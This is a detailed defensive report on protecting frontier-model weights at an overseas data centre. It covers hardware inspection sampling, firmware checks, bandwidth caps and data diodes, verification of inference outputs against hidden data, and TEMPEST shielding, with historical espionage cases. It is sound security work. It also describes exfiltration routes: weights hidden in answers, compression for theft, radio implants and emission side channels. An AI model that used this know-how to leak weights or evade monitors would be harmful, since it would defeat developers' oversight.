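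Some rules respond to the methods the KGB used on the new chancery. Precast concrete made off-site is acceptable only if it comes from the United States by secure transport or a trained monitor watches the work. Inspectors must test at least a tenth of the steel reinforcing bars for hollow spaces. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns that manufacturers' claims that their prefabricated rooms meet SCIF standards may be inaccurate. The same caution applies to suppliers of ready-made server halls.

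### How many machines to inspect

A developer that cannot take every server apart can inspect a random sample. Suppose inspectors had opened five randomly chosen typewriters from the 44 that the NSA brought home, and could recognise any implant. Since 38 were clean, the chance that the first choice was clean was 38/44. If it was, the chance that the second was also clean was 37/43, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 46 per cent chance of finding no implants, and so a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one. For at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one, they would have had to open 17.

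In general, if a delivery of *N* machines contains *k* with implants and inspectors open *n*, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a large delivery this is close to 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *f* is the fraction inspected.

| Machines delivered | Machines with implants | Machines inspected | Chance that an inspection recognises an implant | Chance of finding at least one |
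|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 6 | 5 | 100% | 54% |
| 44 | 6 | 17 | 100% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 100% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 50% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 16 | 100,000 | 0% | 0% |

Finding one implant often leads inspectors to the others, because it shows them what to look for. After the first discovery, the NSA trained other agencies' staff and found the remaining 15. A host that planted many implants would therefore run a high risk of losing them all, along with its chip supply.

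Sampling is much less likely to catch a single implant than widespread tampering. The developer should therefore inspect every machine that will handle encryption keys or control other machines, and rely on sampling only for the thousands of identical servers. It should choose the sample and assign servers to their roles only after delivery, so that nobody handling the crates knows which servers will be inspected or what each will be used for.

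The last line of the table describes the mistake of 1978. X-raying the switch and motor of every typewriter in Moscow would not have revealed a battery-powered implant in the bar. A developer can test its inspection method by having a separate team hide realistic implants in a few servers and counting how many the inspectors find. The test also measures the effect of fatigue, which was a problem in GUNMAN. The technician who found the first implant called it luck and said it would have been easy to miss after so many days of looking at X-rays.

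### Interception and tampering since GUNMAN

The clearest later evidence of interception is a 2010 NSA document, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden and published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014. It described how NSA staff intercepted routers, servers and other network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installed implants, repacked the boxes and put them back in the post. The KGB had used the same method on typewriters.

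American officials have reportedly opened shipments of AI servers too. A Reuters report carried by The Citizen in August 2025 described location trackers hidden in shipments from Dell and Super Micro to catch smugglers diverting chips to China. The trackers were usually in the packaging, but Evertiq's *US uses hidden trackers to monitor AI Chip shipments bound for China* (2025) adds that some were inside the servers. The US government had not confirmed the practice, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. Five people in the supply chain reportedly knew about the trackers but not who had installed them or at what point on the route.

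A smuggling case has exposed a weakness in how inspectors identify machines. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against three people, including Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, over servers sent illegally to China. Prosecutors allege that the group filled warehouses in South-East Asia with non-working copies of the servers to deceive inspectors. According to Fortune (2026), surveillance cameras filmed a contractor, Willy Sun, and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the fakes. The copies allegedly fooled the manufacturer's auditors and the US Commerce Department.

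*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), which values the scheme at $2.5 billion. The case is about smuggling, not espionage, but a spy could use the same trick to replace a genuine server with an altered one, and an inspector who checked only the sticker would approve it.

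The best-known allegation of spying through server hardware remains unproven. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Super Micro circuit boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The attack is technically plausible, but the report is not evidence of how often it happens. There is no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through altered hardware.

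The public evidence is stronger for interception during delivery than for secret changes at the factory. A spy in the delivery chain can pick one customer's crate, whereas an altered production line may send implants to hundreds of customers, any of whom could find them. Protecting shipments should come first, even though this leaves the factory as a possible weak point.

### Applying the rules to a data centre

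Under the SCIF rules, a rack of accelerators would probably count as non-inspectable at most overseas sites. X-rays can reveal an extra board or a modified switch, but a modern server has many layers of circuitry and thousands of parts. Manufacturers also change parts during production, so an unfamiliar component may be harmless. The NSA had the same difficulty when diagrams did not match the delivered machines. A developer needs a trusted example of every version it buys and the manufacturer's help to explain any differences.

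The rules also treat goods from an American supplier as safe to begin with. This is a riskier assumption for electronics than for plasterboard, because an American company's server may contain chips from Taiwan and small components from China. For the most important machines, a developer could put its own inspectors in the final assembly plant, as the rules require for precast concrete.

Power and cooling equipment is easy to neglect because it never handles the weights. But the controllers that run pumps, batteries and circuit breakers are small computers with a permanent power supply. They are often close to the servers and sometimes connected to the manufacturer for remote maintenance. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's forms list generators, switchgear and circuit breaker boards among the items that each project must decide how to inspect. The forms also include a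 question about what protects automatic power and environmental controls from intrusion.

No American rule would keep Chinese equipment out of the Abu Dhabi data centre. The Commerce Department drafted a rule restricting the sale of Chinese equipment for data centres in the United States, but Shah and Feldman report that the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. It would not have covered Abu Dhabi anyway. G42's policy of using only Western hardware helps, but the developer should write that requirement into its contract and extend it to controllers and replacement parts.

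The following treatment would be a reasonable start for a site that holds valuable weights.

| Equipment | Delivery | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that hold keys or control other machines | Courier from the factory to the locked store | Open and X-ray every one; replace the firmware |
| Accelerator servers | Tamper-evident packaging and an escort | Check every seal and firmware version; open a random sample |
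| Network switches and cables with built-in electronics | As for accelerator servers, bought without naming the site | Open every switch on the route out of the secure halls; sample the rest |
| Power and cooling controllers | Tamper-evident packaging | Open a sample; replace the firmware and remove remote access |
| Generators, pumps and switchgear | Ordinary freight, with a monitor at the factory for special orders | Examine on arrival; take apart any added electronics |
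| Racks, pipes and plain metal parts | Ordinary freight | Look for hollow or altered parts; X-ray a sample |

If a crate fails these checks, the developer could return it or use the machine inside in a hall that runs only models no better than the best open ones. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the opening date should make this decision.

### Firmware

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its parts. A server has separate firmware on its main board and in its network cards, drives and power supplies. The most sensitive firmware is probably in the management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart and reconfigure the server remotely even when the main processor is off. Someone who alters this firmware may gain the same control.

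An X-ray cannot reveal altered firmware, since a memory chip looks the same whatever it stores. Spies have also rewritten firmware without touching the hardware. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described spying software that could alter the firmware of hard drives from more than a dozen brands and survive a disk wipe.

Inspectors can check firmware for changes by calculating its hash, a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and comparing it with the manufacturer's. But if they read the firmware through the device itself, altered firmware may return a clean copy. Connecting a separate reader directly to the memory chip is safer but slow, so a developer might do this for a sample of machines and overwrite the firmware on the rest with a trusted version. Attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, can extend the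 check to every start-up.

Updates can introduce the same risk after delivery. Manufacturers sign them cryptographically, but a signature shows only that the file came through the manufacturer's system. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had put malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' network management software, which the company had then signed and sent out. A developer should test each update in its home country and send the approved files to the site, instead of letting machines there fetch updates directly from manufacturers. But it cannot delay updates too long, because old versions may contain flaws that attackers already know.

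### Spare parts, repairs and disposal

Deliveries continue for as long as a data centre runs. If 5 per cent of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day. A host that didn't tamper with equipment during construction would therefore get thousands more chances each year, and staff would have a reason to skip the checks when a repair is urgent.

Before loading any weights, a developer should stock inspected spares, including replacement controllers and power supplies, in a locked store under its control. Technicians should take every part from this store. If it runs out of a part, the machine that needs it should stay off until an inspected one arrives.

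Parts that leave the site need as much care as parts that arrive. A failed drive may still hold readable data, and a manufacturer's warranty may require its return. Encryption protects the data only if the key is kept off the drive and out of a thief's reach. The simplest policy is to buy drives under a contract that lets the developer keep failed ones, and to destroy the failed drives on site while two people watch and record the serial numbers.

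Accelerator boards are too expensive to shred routinely. Their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but other chips on the board can keep firmware, logs or keys. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's forms similarly include a question about whether office copiers and printers have a hard drive or memory that keeps its contents without power. Before sending a board away, a developer should get the manufacturer's list of chips that retain data and erase, remove or destroy them. A returned board should go through the same checks as a new one, because the repair shop has had time to tamper with it.

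Before failed parts are destroyed or returned, inspectors could also check some of them for tampering by comparing them with the reference images taken on arrival. These parts would have spent months within reach of local technicians, and checking them would add little disruption to the site's operation.

A developer should record who held each machine, where it stood and which keys it handled, and keep the record long after the machine is gone. After GUNMAN, the FBI tried to establish which offices had used the 16 bugged typewriters and what secrets the Soviets might have read. It could not, because the State Department routinely destroyed its inventory records every two years. The revised SCIF rules that Stolley and colleagues described in 2025 also emphasise inventory tracking more than the earlier rules did.

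Staff also have to understand the precautions. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist visited the USS *Mount Whitney*, a US Navy command ship, to see how its crew used a tamper-proof canister for encryption keys. The custodian praised the plastic bags the canister came in as excellent for storing fish bait, but had defeated the canister's purpose by taking out all the keys at once instead of one day's supply.

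## Limiting how fast data can leave the site

Inspectors who open one server in ten will miss some implants, so a developer has to plan for a working implant inside the data centre. The developer can still limit how much data leaves the building. This would have done little to protect the Moscow embassy, where a single sentence could be a valuable secret, but it helps protect model weights because they are so large.

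### Conversations, weights and keys

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report, points out that nobody could memorise a model's weights or pass them on by word of mouth. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the transcript of an hour's conversation has about 9,000 words and takes up about 54 kilobytes. The model therefore takes up as much space as the transcripts of about 18 million hours of conversation.

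The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed in bits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, a hidden transmitter would need about seven minutes to send an hour's conversation and 253 years to send the weights.

| Speed | 1 terabyte of weights | The same weights shrunk eightfold | 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 253,000 years | 32,000 years | 4 minutes |
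| 1 kilobit per second | 253 years | 32 years | A quarter of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |

The third column allows for a thief who compresses the weights before sending them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a small open model about 16-fold from its usual 16 bits per parameter. After some retraining, it scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. The example above already uses 8 bits per parameter, so the same method would shrink it about eightfold. A thief can use weights that need retraining first, although a company serving customers could not. A larger model in the same experiments lost more of its ability, but it also got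 less retraining. Nobody outside the AI companies therefore knows how far a frontier model would shrink, but it is prudent to assume at least eightfold.

A very slow leak of weights is tolerable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. Accepting possible leakage of a few kilobits per second makes a data centre much cheaper to secure, because engineers can ignore the faintest hidden channels.

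No practical speed limit is low enough to protect a 256-bit encryption key. Slow hidden channels, such as a weak radio signal or small changes in the timing of messages, threaten keys far more than weights. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted weights, but the host may be able to get those easily. If the developer sends the weights to Abu Dhabi over the internet, they travel through cables that Emirati companies operate. The host could store the encrypted file and wait years for the key to leak. Changing the key afterwards would protect new copies but not the stored one. A developer should therefore use a separate key for each delivery, destroy it once the weights have arrived, and keep the long-term keys in hardware that local staff cannot read.

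Some valuable files are also too small for speed limits to protect well. Companies often customise a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights trained on a customer's own data. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026), an adapter can be only 10 to 200 megabytes. A thief limited to 1 kilobit per second could send out a 100-megabyte adapter in about nine days.

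### A separate zone with few exits

The draft SL5 Standard confines the weights to an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the enclave's boundary to cap the rate of outgoing data. A limit set in software can fail if the machine running it is compromised, but a hardware cap holds even if a thief controls every server in the enclave. Transfers too large for the cap must leave on encrypted drives.

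The idea predates the standard and appears in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt. The post describes a data centre in two parts. The inner part holds the weights and generates answers, while the outer part deals with customers and passes their requests inward. Thick concrete surrounds the inner part, with one entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Optical splitters on the outgoing cable feed several independent meters, which use different hardware so that one supplier's backdoor cannot compromise them all. In case every meter fails, the cable should be physically incapable of carrying the weights out quickly.

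An ordinary data centre sends out other data besides answers to customers. Servers send logs and crash reports to their manufacturers, engineers log in from other countries, and backup systems copy whole disks. A crash report can include part of a machine's memory, which may contain weights. Before setting a cap, the developer has to find all these flows and either stop them or send them through the metered exit. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data, but it did not publish them. It said the work had forced it to understand how data left its internal systems, which also made theft easier to detect.

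A data diode can make a connection physically one-way. In a typical design, one side has a light source and the other a light sensor, with no fibre for a return signal. Hackers cannot reverse the flow by changing software, although someone inside the building could add a second cable. Ordinary internet connections rely on the receiver to confirm each delivery, which a diode prevents, so engineers have to send extra data to make up for losses.

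A site that serves a model needs at least two data diodes, one for incoming questions and one for outgoing answers. The inward link can then be fast enough to load a new model in minutes without giving a thief an equally fast way out. The outward link still needs a speed limit, because a diode controls only the direction of the data.

### How low a cap can go

A cap has to leave room for the answers customers are paying for. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A cap that allowed this much traffic would delay a thief by only one day. A reader of Rinberg's post thought 1 to 10 terabytes was a reasonable estimate for both the size of a model and one data centre's daily output.

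These figures rule out Greenblatt's most hopeful scenario, at least for a popular model. In 2024 Greenblatt thought that a model's compressed answers might add up to less data than its weights over its whole time in service, in which case no thief could send out a full copy. At 1 terabyte a day, a model in service for six months would produce about 180 times its own size. No compression method in use today shrinks text that much, so a cap can delay theft but not make it impossible.

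A developer can lower the cap by sending less data. Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting this reasoning inside the enclave. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user's ten pages of text a day come to 30 kilobytes. One picture a day adds 50 times as much data, half an hour of speech nearly 1,000 times, and half an hour of video nearly 40,000 times. Pictures, speech and video should therefore come from machines outside the enclave. For example, the protected model can send out only text, and a less valuable model can convert it to speech.

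The text also compresses well. Greenblatt proposed putting the same weaker model on both sides of the boundary. Both copies predict each next word, so the inner side needs to send only a few bits for a likely word and more for a surprising one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. A general model reduced them to 18 per cent of their size, and versions specialised by topic reduced them to about 9 per cent.

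The same researchers tried a more extreme method, in which a weak model outside the boundary drafts an answer and then asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. On easier tests, this corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the weak model's mistakes that the strong model could avoid, but on harder ones it corrected only 7 to 38 per cent. Rinberg thinks the method fails too often to be ready for real use.

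### Checking answers for hidden data

A patient thief can stay under any cap by hiding pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a way to limit this. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A second computer with the same model, question and seed should therefore choose the same tokens, apart from a few differences caused by rounding. To hide data, a thief has to change some tokens, and the second computer can detect the changes.

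In a test on an open model with 30 billion parameters, this check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic in which a thief could hide data. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because a computer can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token.

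The following example combines these measures at an overseas site that sends text to 10 million users a day. At 30 kilobytes per user, the figure Brown and colleagues give, the answers total 300 gigabytes a day, or an average of 28 megabits per second.

| Measures | Data a thief could send per day | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for weights shrunk eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at the size of ordinary text | 300 GB | 3.3 days | 10 hours |
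| Cap at a tenth of that, with compressed answers | 30 GB | 33 days | 4 days |
| Cap, and a check of every answer | 1.5 GB | 667 days | 83 days |

The upper two rows assume that the thief takes over the whole outgoing line. As another reader of Rinberg's post pointed out, customers would then get no answers and somebody would soon notice. A thief could realistically use only the spare capacity that the cap allows for busy hours, and only until somebody reacted. A thief restricted to the 1.5 gigabytes in the last row would not disrupt the service in this way. Compressing the answers as well would lengthen the times in that row only slightly, because compression removes the predictable part of a text and hidden data sits in the unpredictable part. The 0.5 per cent figure comes from models far smaller than the ones a developer would most want to protect.

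The checking computer needs its own copy of the weights, so the best place for it is the developer's home country, where the weights already are and the host cannot tamper with the results. But this means sending every question and answer there, which the customers who most need a local data centre may not be allowed to do. For them, the developer would have to put the checking computer in its own locked room near the site. Either way, the check detects theft rather than preventing it, because a user would normally receive an answer before the check was finished.

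The meters need the same independence, because a host that runs the network could falsify their readings. The developer should own and seal the meters, and each one should cryptographically sign its readings and send them to the developer every few minutes. The developer's staff can then compare the readings with the amount of data that reached customers. If a meter stops reporting, the outgoing line should close automatically, even if the cause is probably a power failure. Inspectors also have to trace the cables regularly, since a meter cannot count data that bypasses it.

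MIRI's study deals with a similar problem, in which outside inspectors install monitors in a data centre whose owner they do not trust. It assumes that the owner agrees to the monitoring but will exploit any gap that carries little risk of discovery. This reverses the defender's usual disadvantage, because the owner loses if the inspectors catch it cheating even once. The assumption fits the UAE fairly well, but not a third country working through it.

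### The African Union headquarters

The best-known allegation of mass copying from a foreign-built network concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. China paid for the building, which opened in 2012, and built its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde*, citing anonymous African Union sources, reported that the network had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. According to Quartz's *China “gifted” the African Union a headquarters building*, technicians noticed in January 2017 that data use peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was empty. A later search reportedly found microphones in desks and walls.

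A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called the report "nonsense and groundless accusations" (CNN, 2018). The head of the African Union Commission also rejected it during a visit to Beijing, saying that the organisation had no secret files (Africanews, 2018). But by then the African Union had bought its own servers, declined China's offer to configure them and started to use encryption (Morocco World News, 2018). These steps fit the allegation, but they would also be a sensible response to an unproven suspicion. The public evidence is not enough to establish who copied the data.

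If the report is right, nobody noticed for five years because nobody independent of the network's builder was measuring the data leaving the building. Even a slow connection could have carried a stolen model out in that time. Two hours a night at 1 megabit per second transfers 0.9 gigabytes, so a 1-terabyte model would take about three years.

The timing that exposed the transfers would not stand out at a data centre. An office has quiet hours, but a site in Abu Dhabi that serves customers from Africa to India is busy for much of the night. Staff would instead have to compare the outgoing data with the number and length of the answers the model had produced.

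### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) combines several of these controls in a design for a data centre that runs finished models and does no training. The design is meant to reach SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now considers this kind of data centre buildable with proven technology because the design gives up much of what makes an ordinary data centre useful.

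*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a talk given five months earlier, shows how designers might reach such a result. Comer works at RAND, and the choices in the talk closely match those in the August report. The two engineers started from the losses they wanted to prevent, not from a list of known attacks. They then drew a generic data centre, removed every step and feature it could do without, and worked out what the remaining parts must never do. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside".

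Together, the two sources suggest the following sequence:

1. Reduce the building's job to taking in requests, running a fixed model and returning answers.
2. Divide the equipment into separate zones, so that a thief who breaks into one does not reach the weights in another.
3. Connect the zones with data diodes, so that each link carries data in only one direction.
4. Define exactly which messages may cross each boundary, and prove mathematically that the rules protect the weights and the users' data.
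5. Carry these requirements down to the circuits, using purpose-built equipment with as few functions as possible.
6. Run the building with fixed software, very limited connections, few people on site and tight control over anything that enters.

The mathematical proofs in step 4, known as formal verification, cover every message that the rules allow, including those that no one thought to test. These proofs are practical only for small, simple systems, which is one reason to remove so many features first.

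Comer and Young's design allows delays and interruptions in service, which would rule out most chatbots. Because the software is fixed, repairing a newly discovered flaw or installing a better model is also slow, and a model without a network connection cannot search the web or operate other programs for its users. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer could build one such hall in Abu Dhabi for customers who accept these limits, but could not run all of Stargate UAE this way.

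The financial cost is uncertain. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's earlier report, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. It suggests starting with small government pilots that run models but do not train them, which should cost much less.

RAND's design still needs detailed engineering and a prototype. A proof applies to the circuit as designed, so it would not reveal an implant added during manufacture or delivery. The accelerators and their software are far more complex than a diode or a message filter, so nobody is likely to verify them completely soon. Thiergart and colleagues list the right level for a bandwidth cap as an open question.

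### Theft that a cap cannot stop

A cap on network traffic does not stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits would cheaply prevent the theft of weights, but the estimate covered only thieves who did not get past the building's physical security. The encrypted drives that the SL5 draft allows for large transfers need particular care, because they give staff a legitimate reason to leave with a full copy of the weights.

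Slow leakage can also succeed if the model stays valuable for long enough. In the example above, a thief limited to 1.5 gigabytes a day would have a compressed copy in under three months. To make the theft take two years, the site would have to limit the leak to about 0.17 gigabytes a day, or 16 kilobits per second. The total across all sites matters too, because a thief can take different pieces of the model from Abu Dhabi and another country and then join them.

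Developers could try regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo the rearrangement for a single layer of a small model, though recovering a whole model looked much harder. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records the data centre and time. The mark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A developer with sites in several countries could mark each copy differently to learn which site a stolen model came from.

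A site-wide cap does not prevent distillation either, because the answers that a rival collects to train its own model look like any others. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft guideline for AI data centres. It lists distillation among the threats and calls for monitoring models' inputs and outputs, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary. Limits on each customer would help more than a limit on the whole site, but a rival can spread its questions over many accounts. Brown and colleagues note that imitations usually perform much worse than the original, so rivals still have a reason to steal the weights.

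A cap also does not prevent misuse inside the building. An intruder who controls the servers could run the model for their own purposes and send out only the results, which might be a few pages of text. A host that seized the site would have both the weights and the accelerators to run them, so it would not need to send anything out.

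## Blocking hidden transmitters and unintended signals

Meters on a data centre's outgoing cable cannot count data that leaves by radio. An implant with an ordinary Wi-Fi chip might send 100 megabits per second to a receiver next door, enough for a terabyte of weights in about a day. Computers also give off faint signals as they work, which sometimes reveal the data inside. Metal shielding weakens both kinds of signal but is awkward to build around machines that use megawatts of electricity and need constant cooling. A developer therefore has to choose which rooms to shield and how thoroughly.

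### The Great Seal bug

In August 1945 a Soviet youth organisation gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. Harriman hung it in the library of his residence, Spaso House. A microphone with no battery, wires or electronic parts was hidden behind the eagle's beak, and Soviet intelligence listened through it for about seven years. A December 1952 FBI report, now on the NSA's website, explained how it worked.

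*The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) describes a copper cylinder about 2 centimetres long with a 23-centimetre antenna. A membrane less than 0.01 millimetres thick closed one end, and a flat-topped metal post stood just behind it. A hollow metal chamber like this resonates at a radio frequency set by its dimensions, much as a bottle sounds a particular note when someone blows across the top. This one resonated near 1,700 MHz.

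To listen, Soviet operators aimed a radio beam of that frequency at the house. The antenna picked up the beam, which supplied all the power the bug needed, and sent part of it back. When someone in the library spoke, the sound passed through tiny holes in the wood and shook the membrane, changing the gap between the membrane and the post. This altered the resonance and made the returning signal stronger or weaker. A receiver outside turned these changes back into speech.

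The Americans found the bug because other people could also pick up its signal. In 1951 a British radio operator monitoring Soviet air force traffic heard the voice of the British air attaché. An American operator later overheard a conversation that seemed to come from Spaso House. Searches found nothing, probably because the Soviets switched off the beam whenever a search team arrived. In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, came to stay as a house guest and had the search equipment sent ahead. The new ambassador, George Kennan, dictated an unclassified text to tempt the Soviets into listening, while Bezjian walked around with a receiver that covered a wide range of frequencies. The receiver led him to the carving. The bug carried the serial number 11, which suggests that there were others.

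Accounts of the case conflict. Reuvers and Simons found sources that date the gift to 4 July 1945, 4 August 1945 and even the Yalta conference that February. They date the discovery to 10 September 1952 because an FBI memo mentioned it the next day, but the State Department's history gives 12 September. Hackaday's *Theremin's Bug* (2015) repeats a claim by Peter Wright, a British engineer who studied the device for MI5, that the beam was at 800 MHz and the bug transmitted at 1.6 GHz, but the FBI reported that the bug returned the same frequency it received.

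### How far away the listeners could be

The FBI calculated that a 1-watt transmitter could operate the bug from 591 feet (180 metres). A 900-watt transmitter with high-gain antennas, which concentrate a signal into a narrow beam, could do it from 15 miles (24 kilometres). By November 1952, according to Reuvers and Simons, the FBI had tested the bug over a distance of 75 feet (23 metres).

The beam spreads out on its way to the bug, so its strength there falls with the square of the distance. The reply spreads out in the same way on its return. The received power therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the distance cuts it to a sixteenth:

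received power ∝ *P* × *G*<sub>1</sub> × *G*<sub>2</sub> / *R*<sup>4</sup>

Here *P* is the transmitter's power, *G*<sub>1</sub> and *G*<sub>2</sub> are the gains of the transmitting and receiving antennas, and *R* is the distance. Raising the power 900-fold multiplies the range by the fourth root of 900, or about 5.5, which extends 591 feet to about 3,200 feet. Fifteen miles is 134 times the original range, so the antennas have to increase the range by a further factor of about 24. Their combined gain must therefore be about 360,000 times higher, or 600 times higher at each end. At 1,700 MHz, a dish slightly under 2 metres across could provide that, so the FBI's two figures are consistent if the first was for simple antennas.

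Both figures also assume clear air and a receiver that can pick out a faint reply. Walls weaken the signal, and a strong beam can drown out a reply on the same frequency. The test result is a better guide to what a modest team could do, but a state with a building across the road would need little more than the test achieved.

The US Naval Research Laboratory built a detector that swept a beam from 65 to 3,000 MHz while a loudspeaker played a tone. A bug of this type would return the tone. But the beam would warn the eavesdroppers, so it was better to wait for them to switch on their own beam. The FBI cautioned that the detector would find only this type of bug, and proposed holding secret conversations inside a shielded enclosure. The enclosure would also work against radio bugs that nobody had yet thought of.

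The CIA developed its own versions of these bugs and used one against the Soviet embassy in The Hague in 1958. By 1965 it had largely lost interest, mainly because the bugs needed strong beams, which the Soviets could detect with a receiver in a briefcase. A developer can use the same weakness by installing permanent receivers around a data centre. These can detect a beam even if the eavesdropper switches it off whenever a search team visits.

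A microphone of this kind would be little use for stealing weights, but the same principle works on data cables. Hackaday gives the example of RageMaster, an NSA device in a catalogue leaked in 2013. The device was hidden in a monitor cable. When an operator aimed a radar beam at it from outside, the reflected beam carried the video signal, which let the operator see the screen. In a data centre, such a device could expose what an administrator was typing or reading.

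### TEMPEST

An eavesdropper may not need an implant. When the current in a wire changes, the electromagnetic field around it changes too, and the wire acts as a small antenna. A computer's currents change in patterns that depend on the data it is processing. The same patterns can travel along power cables, and Crypto Museum also lists magnetic fields, sound, vibration and light as possible leaks. TEMPEST is the American name for the study and control of these signals.

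A researcher discovered the problem during the Second World War, according to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*. An oscilloscope across the laboratory jumped each time a Bell Telephone cipher machine encrypted a letter, and the jumps revealed the original message. The military doubted that this was a real threat, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment across the street from an Army code centre in New York, about 80 feet away, and recovered roughly three-quarters of the text.

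Bell then built a shielded and filtered version of the machine, but the Army rejected it. According to an NSA history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the engineers had to practically encase the machine, which trapped heat and made it extremely difficult to maintain. The Army instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications centre. That zone extended only about 50 feet in each direction, so it would not have stopped Bell's own demonstration.

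Engineers still rely on much the same protections, and each has its limits:

- **Distance.** An unintended signal travels only one way, so its power falls with the square of the distance, and doubling the distance leaves a quarter. A better antenna can make up some of the loss.
- **Shielding.** A continuous metal skin reflects and absorbs radio waves, but they escape through gaps at doors, seams and cable holes.
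- **Filtered power lines.** A filter lets through the slow alternation of mains electricity and blocks faster signals. It doesn't hide slow changes in how much power the equipment uses.
- **Optical fibre.** Glass carries light instead of electric current, so it neither radiates data by radio nor acts as an antenna for the equipment it connects. Connector Supplier's *2019 Mil/Aero eBook* (2019) recommends it for meeting TEMPEST requirements.

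Air and optical fibre can pass through a shield in narrow metal tubes, because radio waves cannot travel far down a tube that is too narrow for their wavelength. A tube 1 centimetre wide and several centimetres long blocks nearly everything below about 17 GHz, and builders make air vents from honeycombs of such tubes. A copper cable run through such a tube would carry signals out.

A developer who only follows the SCIF rules could leave gaps in its shielding. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, from In Compliance Magazine, points out that the rules describe a radio barrier for the walls but set no requirements for shielded doors, filters or air vents. American rules also don't require shielding everywhere. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a US defence checklist, asks whether someone has assessed the risk and consulted a certified TEMPEST specialist, particularly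 at sites outside the continental United States. A private developer has no such specialist to consult, so it would have to hire people with that experience.

### Recovering weights from a chip's emissions

Researchers have recovered the weights of small neural networks from the emissions of the chips running them. The usual method works because a chip uses energy when a stored bit flips. If a register, a small store inside the chip, changes from 0011 to 0101, two bits flip. The attacker records the chip's emissions while it processes thousands of known inputs. For each possible value of a weight, the attacker calculates how many bits should have flipped with each input. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably correct.

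In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They had to open the device and place a probe beside the chip. On the older board they recorded for ten days, collecting about 15 million measurements, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate. At five minutes each, a trillion weights would take one computer 9.5 million years, or a million computers nearly ten years. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access, which a developer may struggle to do abroad.

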